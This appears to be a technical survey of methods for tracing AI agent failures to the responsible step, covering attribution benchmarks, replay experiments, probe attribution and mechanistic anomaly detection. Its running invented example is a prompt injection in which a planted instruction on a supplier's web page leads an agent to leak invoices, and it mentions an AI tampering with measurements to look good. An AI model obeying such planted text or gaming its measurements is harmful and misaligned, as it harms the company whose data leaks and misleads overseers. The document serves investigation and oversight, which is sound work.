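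In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the written reasoning stops right after the injected error, which is another clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained small models on these labels, and all of them scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not seen the labels, fell by at most nine. High scores from models trained on planted errors therefore need this kind of check. TrajBench also consists of altered runs, but Xu and Gao did not audit it.

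They also compared planted and natural failures directly, on a benchmark called AFTraj. The one-step word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in that test was planted. The results on natural failures matter more to an investigator, because the errors behind a real alert weren't planted with a benchmark's tools.

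### Following an error from step to step

An early mistake makes later steps wrong too, so a judge that looks for wrong steps may find several and pick a late one. Rafi and colleagues designed FALAT to separate the steps that introduce an error from those that only pass it on.

FALAT first has a language model describe how the task should have gone. It gives the model the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, so the agents' flawed reasoning can't bias the description. FALAT then summarises the trajectory at two levels of detail and lists the steps that don't fit the description.

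Next, FALAT labels the relation between each pair of listed steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, and an earlier step may also lead nowhere. FALAT drops steps whose effects never reach the final output and traces inherited errors to their source. From the three strongest remaining candidates, it picks the earliest one whose correction should have produced the right answer. It then compares this choice with the two steps on either side.

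On the invoice run, FALAT should drop step 2, because step 3 corrects it. Steps 6 to 8 build on the plan at step 5, so the search should lead back there. FALAT doesn't re-run anything, so the final check is only a language model's judgement of what a correction would have done.

The table shows how often each method found the exact step on Who&When. Rafi and colleagues took the first three rows from the AgenTracer work. CHIEF is an earlier method that reconstructs a causal graph of the run and searches it backwards.

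| Method | 126 short runs | 58 hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading directly | 25.9% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading directly | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF with MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |

AgenTracer-8B roughly matches Claude Sonnet 4 and is small enough for an operator to run cheaply. FALAT improves on both, but its best lead over AgenTracer-8B on the hand-crafted runs is about five runs, since each run is worth 1.7 points. FALAT's summaries contributed the most. Removing them lowered the score of a version using GPT-5.4-Mini from 42.0% to 31.7% on the short runs. Rafi and colleagues say FALAT can miss links between distant steps because it processes the record in separate windows.

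DeFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, also traces dependencies. In one of their examples, a team of agents has to count the films that two rankings share. One agent retrieves a table at step 12, another compares the rankings at step 16, and the team answers "five" at step 19, but the right answer is six. The retrieved table contains the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the error can't have come from step 12. The second agent left the film out of the comparison at step 16, and both DeFA and the human annotators identify that step as the responsible one.

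Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of these links by removing them from the final judgement while keeping the same candidate steps and evidence. Step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

### Where current models stand

DeFA has the highest step accuracy in Deng and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, which they ran with three models from 2026. These are the results on Who&When:

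| Model | All at once | Best of the seven other methods | DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of model. With the best method, the model picked the wrong step about half the time. None of these tests included the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may do better.

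Scores for the same procedure also differ between papers. In Rafi and colleagues' table, Claude Sonnet 4 scored well above what the three newer models achieved here in a single reading, probably in part because the tests used different prompts. Only score differences within the same comparison are good evidence that one method beats another.

On 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, DeFA found the exact step in 76.3% to 80.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% to 71.7% for the all-at-once procedure. Deng and colleagues did not train DeFA on the benchmark's labels, so it can't have learned the clues that Xu and Gao's trained models relied on. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones.

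Accuracy falls steeply in long runs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of the Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. The Anthropic incident record with nearly 1,900 actions is more than ten times as long as the longest of these runs.

### Learning from runs that went well

OAT, the method of Yeh and colleagues, needs no labelled errors. It learns what successful runs look like and gives each step of a failed run an anomaly score. For each step, OAT averages a language model's final-layer activations over all the tokens and condenses them into 64 numbers, hₜ. It treats these numbers as points on a smooth path through the run. A small neural network learns from successful runs to reconstruct each point from the request and from how the path changes over time. The score of a step is its reconstruction error,

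eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

where ĥₜ is the reconstruction. OAT then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag about 20% of the steps in successful runs.

They collected 103 successful and 88 failed runs by Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and trained OAT on about 80% of the successful ones. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are real errors with the share of real errors that the method flags. OAT reached 0.435 with the threshold and 0.420 with the top three steps. GPT-5 reached only 0.181, less than the 0.255 from picking one step at random, so OAT's lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of its accuracy. Two standard anomaly detectors that score each step separately both reached 0.411. Most of OAT's advantage therefore seems to come from learning what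 normal steps look like, and modelling the path seems to add only a little.

On Who&When, OAT's top three steps included the labelled one in 45.1% of runs, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5, but OAT had three picks per run and GPT-5 had one. Only 15.0% of OAT's picks were correct, compared with 13.7% for a single random pick. The threshold version of OAT did somewhat better, at 18.4%. OAT's clearest advantage is speed. Once the activations are available, it takes about 16 milliseconds per run, while GPT-5 takes about 38 seconds.

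Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be anomalous without being a cause, or the reverse. In the cases where OAT missed the labelled error, its scores often rose gradually over a series of poor plans, and it reliably flagged the steps where the agent described the failure, so the visible symptom scored higher than the earlier cause. On Who&When, the highest-scoring step was as likely to come after the labelled error as before it.

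The first step above the threshold came before the labelled error in 68% of the runs. Yeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that OAT tends to find the onset of a failure. But a threshold that flags one normal step in five will often raise a false alarm before the error, and that would count here as early detection.

In the invoice run, a model of this kind may not distinguish the plan at step 5 from any other plan, while sending files to an unfamiliar address at step 8 stands out. OAT also counts a run as successful if it completes the task, so its training examples of normal behaviour could include runs like this one, which delivered the summary but also leaked the invoices.

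*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) makes the related objection that successful runs contain no information about which errors are decisive. Its method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without step labels and scores higher than OAT.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

If an agent has done the same task many times, an investigator can look for events that are common in the failed runs and rare in the others. Software engineers have long used this approach, called spectrum analysis, to find faulty lines of code. FAMAS applies it to teams of agents. According to Deng and colleagues, it uses the variation across repeated executions to estimate how suspicious each part of a run is.

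One widely used formula from software testing, Ochiai, shows the principle:

suspicion = F(e) / √( F · R(e) )

Here F is the number of failed runs, R(e) is the number of runs that contain event e, and F(e) is the number of failed runs that contain e. Suppose the company's agent in the invented example handles the invoices 20 times and leaks them in six of those runs.

| Event | Runs that contain it | Leaks among them | Suspicion |
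|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong folder | 8 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Fetches the supplier's page | 10 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Plans to comply | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Sends the files | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

The comparison gives good reason to set the wrong folder aside, which a judge reading a single record might not do. It also doesn't require an opinion about how the task should have gone. But the investigator needs many runs under similar conditions, including some that failed, and must recognise the same event in differently worded steps. For a rare leak, there may be only one failed run to study.

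The plan and the sending get the same score because they always occur together. More runs will separate their scores only if an agent sometimes makes the plan but doesn't carry it out. To find out whether correcting the plan would have prevented the leak, the investigator has to change the plan and let the agent continue.

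## Finding the responsible step by re-running the agent

Replay means restarting an agent from a recorded step, with or without a change, to see what happens. To test a suspected cause this way, an investigator:

1. restores the situation just before a step, including the agent's conversation history, its files and the state of its tools
2. changes one thing, such as a tool result or the agent's plan
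3. lets the agent continue many times
4. lets it continue equally often from the same point without the change, as a control
5. compares how often the outcome occurs.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can act differently each time it faces the same situation. The effect of a change is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome | no change) − P(outcome | change)

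In the invented invoice case, the investigator restores the run to just before step 5, when the agent has read the supplier's page but hasn't made a plan. The agent then sends the files out in 70 of 100 runs. With the planted instruction removed from the page, it does so in 1 of 100. The effect is 69 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

±1.96 √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 100) ≈ ±0.09

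or about 9 points either way. With ten runs of each kind, the interval would be about three times as wide, which is still good enough for an effect this large. Smaller effects need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points, the investigator may need around 400 runs with the change and 400 without.

The control matters because the agent avoids the leak in 30 of 100 runs even when nothing has changed. An investigator who makes a useless change and re-runs the agent once therefore has a 30% chance of seeing the leak disappear. Requiring the leak to disappear in two runs in a row cuts this to 9%.

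### What re-running adds to reading

Sometimes the record fits two explanations equally well. For example, a tool call may have failed because of a timeout or because the agent gave it the wrong arguments. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove a limit on what reading can achieve in such cases. If the two causes have prior probabilities λ and 1 − λ, no way of analysing the record can bring the chance of choosing the wrong repair below

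λ(1 − λ)β²

where β measures how much the evidence expected under one cause overlaps with that expected under the other, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). With equally likely causes and an overlap of 0.8, the limit is 16%. Replay can produce new evidence. If three further checks each have an overlap of 0.5, the chance of error falls to 5% or less for an investigator who uses the results perfectly.

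Wang and colleagues also ran a replay study on a coding agent. They re-ran each task's recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment), let the agent continue, and graded its work with the task's own tests. A language model diagnosed 298 failed runs and proposed corrections. A correction counted only if it also worked in a second replay. Correcting one step turned 50.3% of the failures into successes, and allowing up to five corrections raised this to 67.1%.

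To measure how often the diagnosis was right, they planted single faults in successful runs. About 36% of the faults made the run fail. Across 1,354 of these failures, the model almost always listed the right kind of fault among its candidates, but it named the exact step (a single message) only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time.

These were different runs from the natural failures, but together the results suggest that a correction can work at a step other than the original mistake. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agent teams, likewise found that different edits could each repair the same failure. A successful repair shows that the run could still be saved at that step, but doesn't establish that the step went wrong.

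### Why early steps take credit for later ones

An investigator without a particular suspect can redraw each step in turn, keeping the earlier steps as recorded and letting the agent choose that step and everything after it again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses this as the basic test for finding the cause of a failure. Applied to the invoice run, it might give these invented results:

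| Restarted just before | Leaks in 100 runs | Drop from the recorded leak, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, opens the wrong folder | 34 | 66 | 57 to 75 |
| Step 4, fetches the page | 36 | 64 | 55 to 73 |
| Step 5, plans to comply | 70 | 30 | 21 to 39 |
| Step 6, packs the files | 98 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| Step 8, sends the files | 99 | 1 | 0 to 3 |

Step 2 has the largest measured effect, although opening the wrong folder had nothing to do with the leak. Restarting there also resamples step 4, where the agent might not fetch the page, and step 5, where it might ignore the instruction, so the effect measured for step 2 includes the effects of both.

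Shah chooses the latest step whose interval still excludes zero, which here is step 5. From step 6 onwards, re-running the agent almost never prevents the leak. Step 5 is therefore the last step at which a new decision could still have prevented it, and Shah calls this the point of commitment.

However, the step picked under this rule depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs from each point and the same leak rates, even the one-point drop at step 8 would be statistically distinguishable from zero, so an investigator following the rule would pick step 8. Also requiring a minimum effect, such as 10 points, avoids this.

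Comparing neighbouring rows of the table shows how the leak rate changes from step to step. Once the agent has taken steps 2 and 3 as recorded, the rate is 36% instead of 34%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fetching the page raises it to 70%, and the plan raises it to 98%. In this comparison, the wrong folder no longer misleadingly appears responsible for the leak. Fetching the page contributed as much as the plan did, even though looking up a supplier wasn't an error. The rates show where the leak became likely, but the reviewer still has to judge which of those steps the agent should have taken differently.

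Some failures have no responsible step. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a given point in a run with the chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures by agents using Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, 13 became more likely at some point during the run. Five were already present at the start, which suggests the agent couldn't do the task, and the other seven were unstable.

Failures that need two bad steps cause a different problem. If the investigator keeps one of the steps as recorded and changes the other, the failure disappears, so each step looks fully responsible. If the investigator lets the other step vary, each can look irrelevant. For these cases, Shah keeps different sets of steps as recorded and computes Shapley values from the resulting failure rates. In a simulated process with two joint causes and one irrelevant step, the method gave the causes 0.44 and 0.45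 and the irrelevant step about 0. The three values total 0.91, which agreed with the exact calculation.

### Four ways to intervene

Besides redrawing a step, Causal Agent Replay can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and DoVer supply corrections instead. CausalFlow tries corrections at every step except the last, while REFLECT and DoVer diagnose a suspected error before correcting it.

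| Method | What it changes | What it runs again | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | One step, tool result, history or model | Everything after the change, many times | Simulated processes with known causes |
| CausalFlow | One step at a time, with three proposed corrections for each | The later steps on programming tasks; elsewhere a model predicts or grades the outcome | Share of failures repaired on four benchmarks |
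| REFLECT | The conversation, by adding a repair message | The agent, from the recorded conversation | Accuracy of the chosen step on four benchmarks |
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | The rest of the run, three times | Share of failed attempts repaired and diagnoses confirmed or refuted |

Redrawing a step and replacing it with a better one can lead to different conclusions. At step 8 of the invoice run, redrawing almost never prevents the leak, but replacing the action with a refusal always does. Redrawing shows how likely the same agent was to prevent the failure, whereas replacement shows whether a correct action would have prevented it. *AgenTracer*, whose pipeline produces training data for failure attribution, replaces actions with correct ones from an oracle.

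CausalFlow gives each step a causal responsibility score:

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of 1[the run succeeds when proposal k replaces sᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and K is 3, so a step scores 1 if any of the three corrections works. The formula doesn't compare these runs with runs where the step is left unchanged, so a step can score high by chance. In the invoice example, an agent restarted at step 2 avoids the leak 66% of the time anyway. The chance that at least one of three such runs avoids it is about 96%, so the wrong folder would almost certainly score 1.

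Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. Only the 201 repairs on programming tasks were tested by running code. For the other tasks, which covered arithmetic, web search and medical questions, a language model judged whether the corrected run would succeed or had succeeded. When people checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks, they agreed with the model on 91% and 86% of the cases they could decide.

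The prompt for writing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out lowered the success rate of the proposed corrections from 63% to 41% on the web-search questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but not on arithmetic or programming. Someone investigating a leak doesn't need to know a right answer, because the only outcome to check is whether the files left the company.

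CausalFlow reports a precision of 0.68 to 0.84, counting a flagged step as correct if some correction to that step makes the run succeed. The method uses the same criterion to flag steps, and the paper doesn't compare the flagged steps with independent labels, so the precision is less informative than it sounds.

REFLECT has better safeguards against a misleading repair. It diagnoses a step, writes a correction, and uses the result of the replay to revise its choice of step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that REFLECT adds the correction as a message in the recorded conversation. As controls, it tries placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. If these work as well as the original correction, the repair is weak evidence of where the error was. Lin and colleagues report that REFLECT located errors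 more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model on all four benchmarks, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

DoVer works with teams in which one agent, the coordinator, makes plans and instructs the others. It divides the record into attempts wherever the coordinator makes a new plan, then has a language model find a suspected error in each attempt. DoVer rewrites the coordinator's plan or message at that point and runs the team three more times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little or no extra progress.

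The repairs succeeded in 17.6% of runs on tasks from the Who&When benchmark, 27.5% on easier web tasks and 49.0% on mathematics problems. These figures also lack a control in which the agent is rerun without an edit. If such a rerun would succeed 30% of the time, a useless edit would pass validation 22% of the time.

The share of diagnoses left undecided ranged from 29% on the easier web tasks to 67% on the hardest set. In one run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page, so the run didn't test the diagnosis. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the previously undecided cases. In another run, DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, which the agent had already opened. When DoVer had the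 agent open the file again, the team still failed, so DoVer correctly rejected the diagnosis.

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the human labels for 29 Who&When runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the clear labels and only 7% of the uncertain ones. The labels therefore partly explain the low scores of methods that read the record.

### Replaying single sentences of reasoning

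A single step can contain pages of reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, look inside the reasoning by restarting a model before each sentence and letting it write a different one. They define the importance of sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each distribution comes from 100 continuations.

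The replacement must differ in meaning from the original, because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. For example, suppose that in 71 of the 100 invoice runs restarted before step 5, the agent again plans to comply, and 70 of these runs end in a leak. None of the 29 runs with a different plan do. The leak rate is 98% under the recorded plan and 70% across all 100 restarted runs, so the plan appears to add only 28 points. Using only the 29 runs with a different plan, where the leak rate is 0%, gives a difference of 98 points, which is a better measure of how much the plan mattered.

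Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to study 20 reasoning records on ten difficult math problems. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences in which it calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, ranks calculations as most important, but earlier plans may have made those calculations almost inevitable. Anthropic also resampled a model's decisions when it investigated one of its security incidents.

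If the investigator deletes a sentence about following the page's instruction, the agent may reach the same conclusion two sentences later, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls an idea's tendency to return its resilience, and measures it by how many times an investigator must intervene to keep the idea out. Its stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never appears.

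### Checking that the replay matches the original

All of these tests assume that the investigator has restored the situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on part of its history should test the claim by changing only that part and re-running the agent. They also want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely restored runs agree with a reference run. By their account, none of the four methods in the table above reports one, and neither does *Who&When Pro*, which uses replay to create labelled failures.

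They describe four kinds of change to a history. In the invoice run, these could be:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Remove the planted instruction |
| Change the source | Keep the same words but attribute them to the user |
| Use a neutral substitute | Replace the instruction with harmless text of the same length |
| Insert an error | Add the instruction to a run that didn't contain it |

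Changing the source shows whether the agent complied because of the words or because of who seemed to have written them. The neutral substitute controls for the length of the text. The timing of a change also matters, because by step 8 the agent has already packed the files and drafted a message. Removing the instruction at that point creates a situation that would rarely arise naturally, in which an agent has prepared to send the files for no apparent reason.

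Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how reliably a snapshot restores a run. They used 24 states from a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model was involved. The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, and the restored processes used the live run's random seed, the starting number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers.

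The restored runs nevertheless diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one, about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers. The snapshot didn't record the live run's position in its random sequence, so different tool calls failed after the restart. When the researchers saved and restored this position as well, the restored runs matched the live run in all 24 states.

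Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all restarted from the same wrong position. To detect the error, an investigator has to compare a restored copy with the live run or with one rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the start. In another environment, restoring a copied database had no effect because the software kept using the version in its memory, and it showed no error message.

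The final grade never changed in these tests because the program retried failed calls until they worked, so comparing only the outcomes would have hidden the differences. The experiment can't show whether those differences would change what a language model does next.

To compare leak rates of 70% and 1%, the investigator only needs restored runs that behave like live ones on average. Claims about one particular run, with its particular random events, require exact replay, which may be impossible with a model on someone else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same input and seed, none of the four comparable calls gave the same output, while all 34 did on a server they controlled.

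### Cost and actions that can't safely be repeated

Testing every part of a long record takes a lot of compute. The reasoning records in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Running 100 continuations from each sentence means 14,400 continuations per record. If each continuation covers half the record on average, that is roughly 30 million tokens. Applying the same procedure to Anthropic's incident record, which has nearly 1,900 actions, would take about 190,000 agent runs, many of which could last hours.

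An investigator can avoid most of these re-runs by reading the record first and testing only a few likely steps, as REFLECT and DoVer do. The investigator can also use binary search to find the point where the outcome becomes likely. For 1,900 actions, this takes about 11 restart points, or 1,100 runs if the agent is re-run 100 times from each point. Binary search can miss the right point if the probability of the outcome rises and falls several times.

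Shortening the record also helps find the responsible step. Wang and colleagues removed steps from failed coding runs and checked whether the same tests still failed. In the median run, 8 of the 129 messages were enough to reproduce the failure. In one 103-step run, the researchers rejected the first two shortened versions because they reproduced only 5 of the 14 failing tests. A different selection of 12 steps reproduced all 14. In the invoice run, this method could drop the wrong folder at step 2 while keeping the request, the invoices and the supplier's page.

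CausalFlow's repairs cost between $0.05 and $0.15 each in model fees, but its tasks were short and a model judged many of the outcomes. Preparing a system for replay can also take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for DoVer because the published logs contained only the agents' messages, which weren't enough to restart the runs. They say adding checkpoints to the two agent systems took substantial engineering effort.

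Replay can also repeat the harm under investigation. With real tools, the 100 control runs from step 5 would send the company's invoices to the attacker about 70 more times. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated tools in demonstrations. For the invoice leak, the investigator can stop each run when the agent requests to send the message, and count the request as a leak without carrying it out.

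Re-running the agent is harder when later steps depend on what an action does. If the agent makes a payment or deletes a file and then reacts to the result, the investigator needs a simulated tool that returns a realistic response, since an implausible one could change the agent's next decision. The supplier's page should come from the recorded copy, because the attacker may have changed or removed the live version. If nobody can simulate an action's consequences well, the investigator can safely test only the agent's decision to take it.

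## Tracing an alert to features inside the model

An investigator who can't safely replay a run can still look inside the model. If the monitor is a probe, the investigator can get the activations by passing the recorded text through the model once more, without rerunning any tool calls. They can then find out which internal parts or concepts raised the score above the threshold. This is most useful to the person who maintains the monitor, because a probe can raise a correct alert for a bad reason.

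### Splitting one score over its sources

The layers of a language model don't replace the activation they receive. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result to it. By the time a probe reads the activation x, it is a plain sum:

x = e + Σ hⱼ + Σ mₗ

Here e is the starting vector for the token and hⱼ is what attention head j has added. The term mₗ is what the MLP block in layer l has added. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The score of a linear probe with weights θ, leaving aside its constant, splits in the same way:

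θᵀx = θᵀe + Σ θᵀhⱼ + Σ θᵀmₗ

This split is exact, but a reviewer can learn little from it. A finding such as "The MLP block in layer 14 contributed 1.9" is hard to act on because one block responds to thousands of unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder provides units that are easier to read. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature. People or language models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most. The rewriting is never perfect, so the score splits into

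θᵀx = Σ fᵢ θᵀdᵢ + θᵀb + θᵀ(error)

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction, b is the autoencoder's constant, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The equation holds only with the error term included. The features alone give an approximation.

Suppose the company in the invented invoice case also runs a probe for data leaks, with an alert threshold of 4.5. The probe's score on the outside address at step 8 is 5.0.

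| Part | Activity | Match with the probe (θᵀdᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: address outside the company | 4.0 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Feature: attached files | 2.2 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Constant | | | 0.2 |
| Unexplained error | | | 1.1 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The error accounts for 1.1 points, or 22% of the score, as much as the attached files do. Without it, the total is 3.9, below the threshold. The reviewer can therefore say that the outside address contributed most, but not that the two features explain the alert. The error might come from a concept that the dictionary doesn't contain, and that concept could be the one that matters, such as the planted instruction.

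An autoencoder that is accurate overall can still have a large error in the one direction the probe uses, because training reduces the total size of the error. If the activation has length 10 and the error has length 3, the error has only 9% of the activation's squared length. But if θ has length 1, that error could contribute anything from −3 to +3 to the score of 5.0.

The split also uses a baseline of zero activity, which may not be normal. If the agent emails suppliers all day, the outside-address feature might average 3.5 in harmless runs. It would then contribute about 2.3 points to an ordinary score, so only 0.3 of its 2.6 points would be unusual. If attached files are rare in those runs, nearly all of their 1.1 points would be unusual, and they would now rank first.

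### Following the score back through a graph

The table lists the features present where the probe reads the activation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding where these features came from, called Concept-Targeted Attribution. It builds on attribution graphs, which trace a model's choice of next word back through a network of features.

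The graphs use transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding an activation it reproduces what an MLP block computes. The version Palit and colleagues used works across layers, so one feature can contribute to several later blocks and doesn't have to reappear as a new feature in each. The method then freezes the attention patterns and the other non-linear parts of the model at the values they had for this text. What remains is linear, so the strength of the link between two features is a sum of products:

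link = Σₛ dₛᵀ Jₛ g

where dₛ is what the earlier feature writes into layer s, Jₛ describes how the frozen model carries it forward, and g is the direction to which the later feature responds. To keep the graph readable, the software retains the features that account for 80% of the total effect.

Palit and colleagues ended the graph at the probe's score instead of the next word. Their example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...", after which the model predicts "removed". A graph that ends at "removed" explains this harmless continuation but doesn't directly show how the model detected that the quoted message was toxic.

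Each feature in the graph also has a position in the text. In the invoice run, an investigator could in principle start from the address at step 8 and follow the links back through several intermediate features to words on the supplier's page. TokenScore goes back only one step. But because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to the page.

Palit and colleagues tested whether the graphs identify features that drive the probe. They built two graphs per prompt, one for the probe's score and one for the next word, then removed features from the model and measured the effects. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each cell shows the change in the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts where the next word changed.

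| Concept | Score before | Removing features only in the probe's graph | Removing features only in the next word's graph | Removing features in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4; 0% | +0.4; 100% | −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1; 0% | +0.5; 92% | +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | 0.0; 100% | −38.9; 67% |

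Removing about 190 features from the probe's graph cut the toxicity score by 60%, while removing about 350 from the other graph hardly changed it. The drop therefore isn't just a result of damaging the model. The first column of changes also shows that features can raise a monitor's score without affecting what the model writes next, so the features behind an alert may not explain the model's behaviour.

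Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and generating text use largely separate circuits, but the circuits look less separate in the last column. For toxicity, the shared features mattered as much as those found only in the probe's graph, and for truthfulness they accounted for 93% of the score. The reasoning results are hard to interpret because the probe gave all the test prompts negative scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result was similar, but the truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time and removing its features had no measurable effect.

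The graphs can also help check what a probe measures. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active for good and bad film reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. One of the main truthfulness features responded to place names, and the training data included statements about cities, such as which country each is the capital of. An operator who found such a feature in a deployed probe would have reason to distrust its alerts on other subjects.

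Using the method on agents would go far beyond what Palit and colleagues tested, because they limited their data to texts of 60 tokens or fewer. Transcoders are also so expensive to train that few models have them. A concept that the transcoder misses, or merges with another, can't appear correctly in the graph.

Individual neurons would avoid some of these problems. An MLP block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant, so splitting a probe's score over neurons leaves no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. Researchers turned to autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an explanation needs no more neurons than autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its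 verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required naming the capital of a city's state, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

This makes neurons a reasonable choice for an investigator whose model has no autoencoder. Even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret, though, because someone still has to work out what each one responds to, and an agent's decision to obey a web page is more complex than grammar or geography.

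### Detecting unusual internal processes

A probe detects only the behaviour that its labels describe. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, is meant to catch problems nobody has described in advance. The detector learns what happens inside a model on trusted inputs, then flags outputs that the model seems to have produced in some other way. Erik Jenner, who works on experimental versions, gives the example of an AI that tampers with measurements to make its results look good. The reported numbers may look normal even though an abnormal process produced them. Jenner also notes that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous process.

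EleutherAI, a research group, tried to build such detectors with attribution patching. This technique estimates how much each internal part of a model affects its output:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

where a is the part's actual activation, a′ is a replacement such as its average, and y is the output, in this case the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Making the replacement for real would require a separate run of the model for each part. Attribution patching uses the gradient ∂y/∂a instead, which a computer can calculate for all parts at once. The result is only an estimate, because it assumes that the output changes in a straight line.

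EleutherAI estimated the effects of the attention heads and compared them with the usual effects on trusted inputs. It hoped that an unusual answer would depend on different heads even if the activations looked ordinary, which would also point a reviewer to those heads. However, none of the methods based on these effects consistently beat simpler ones that use only the activations, such as measuring their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average.

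Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the experiments in full in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

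No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The best method with access to unlabelled test data reached an average AUC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every task except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for some of those tasks, so there was nothing to detect. But the detectors also did badly when Llama judged sentiment and compared city populations, two tasks for which it had learned the rule.

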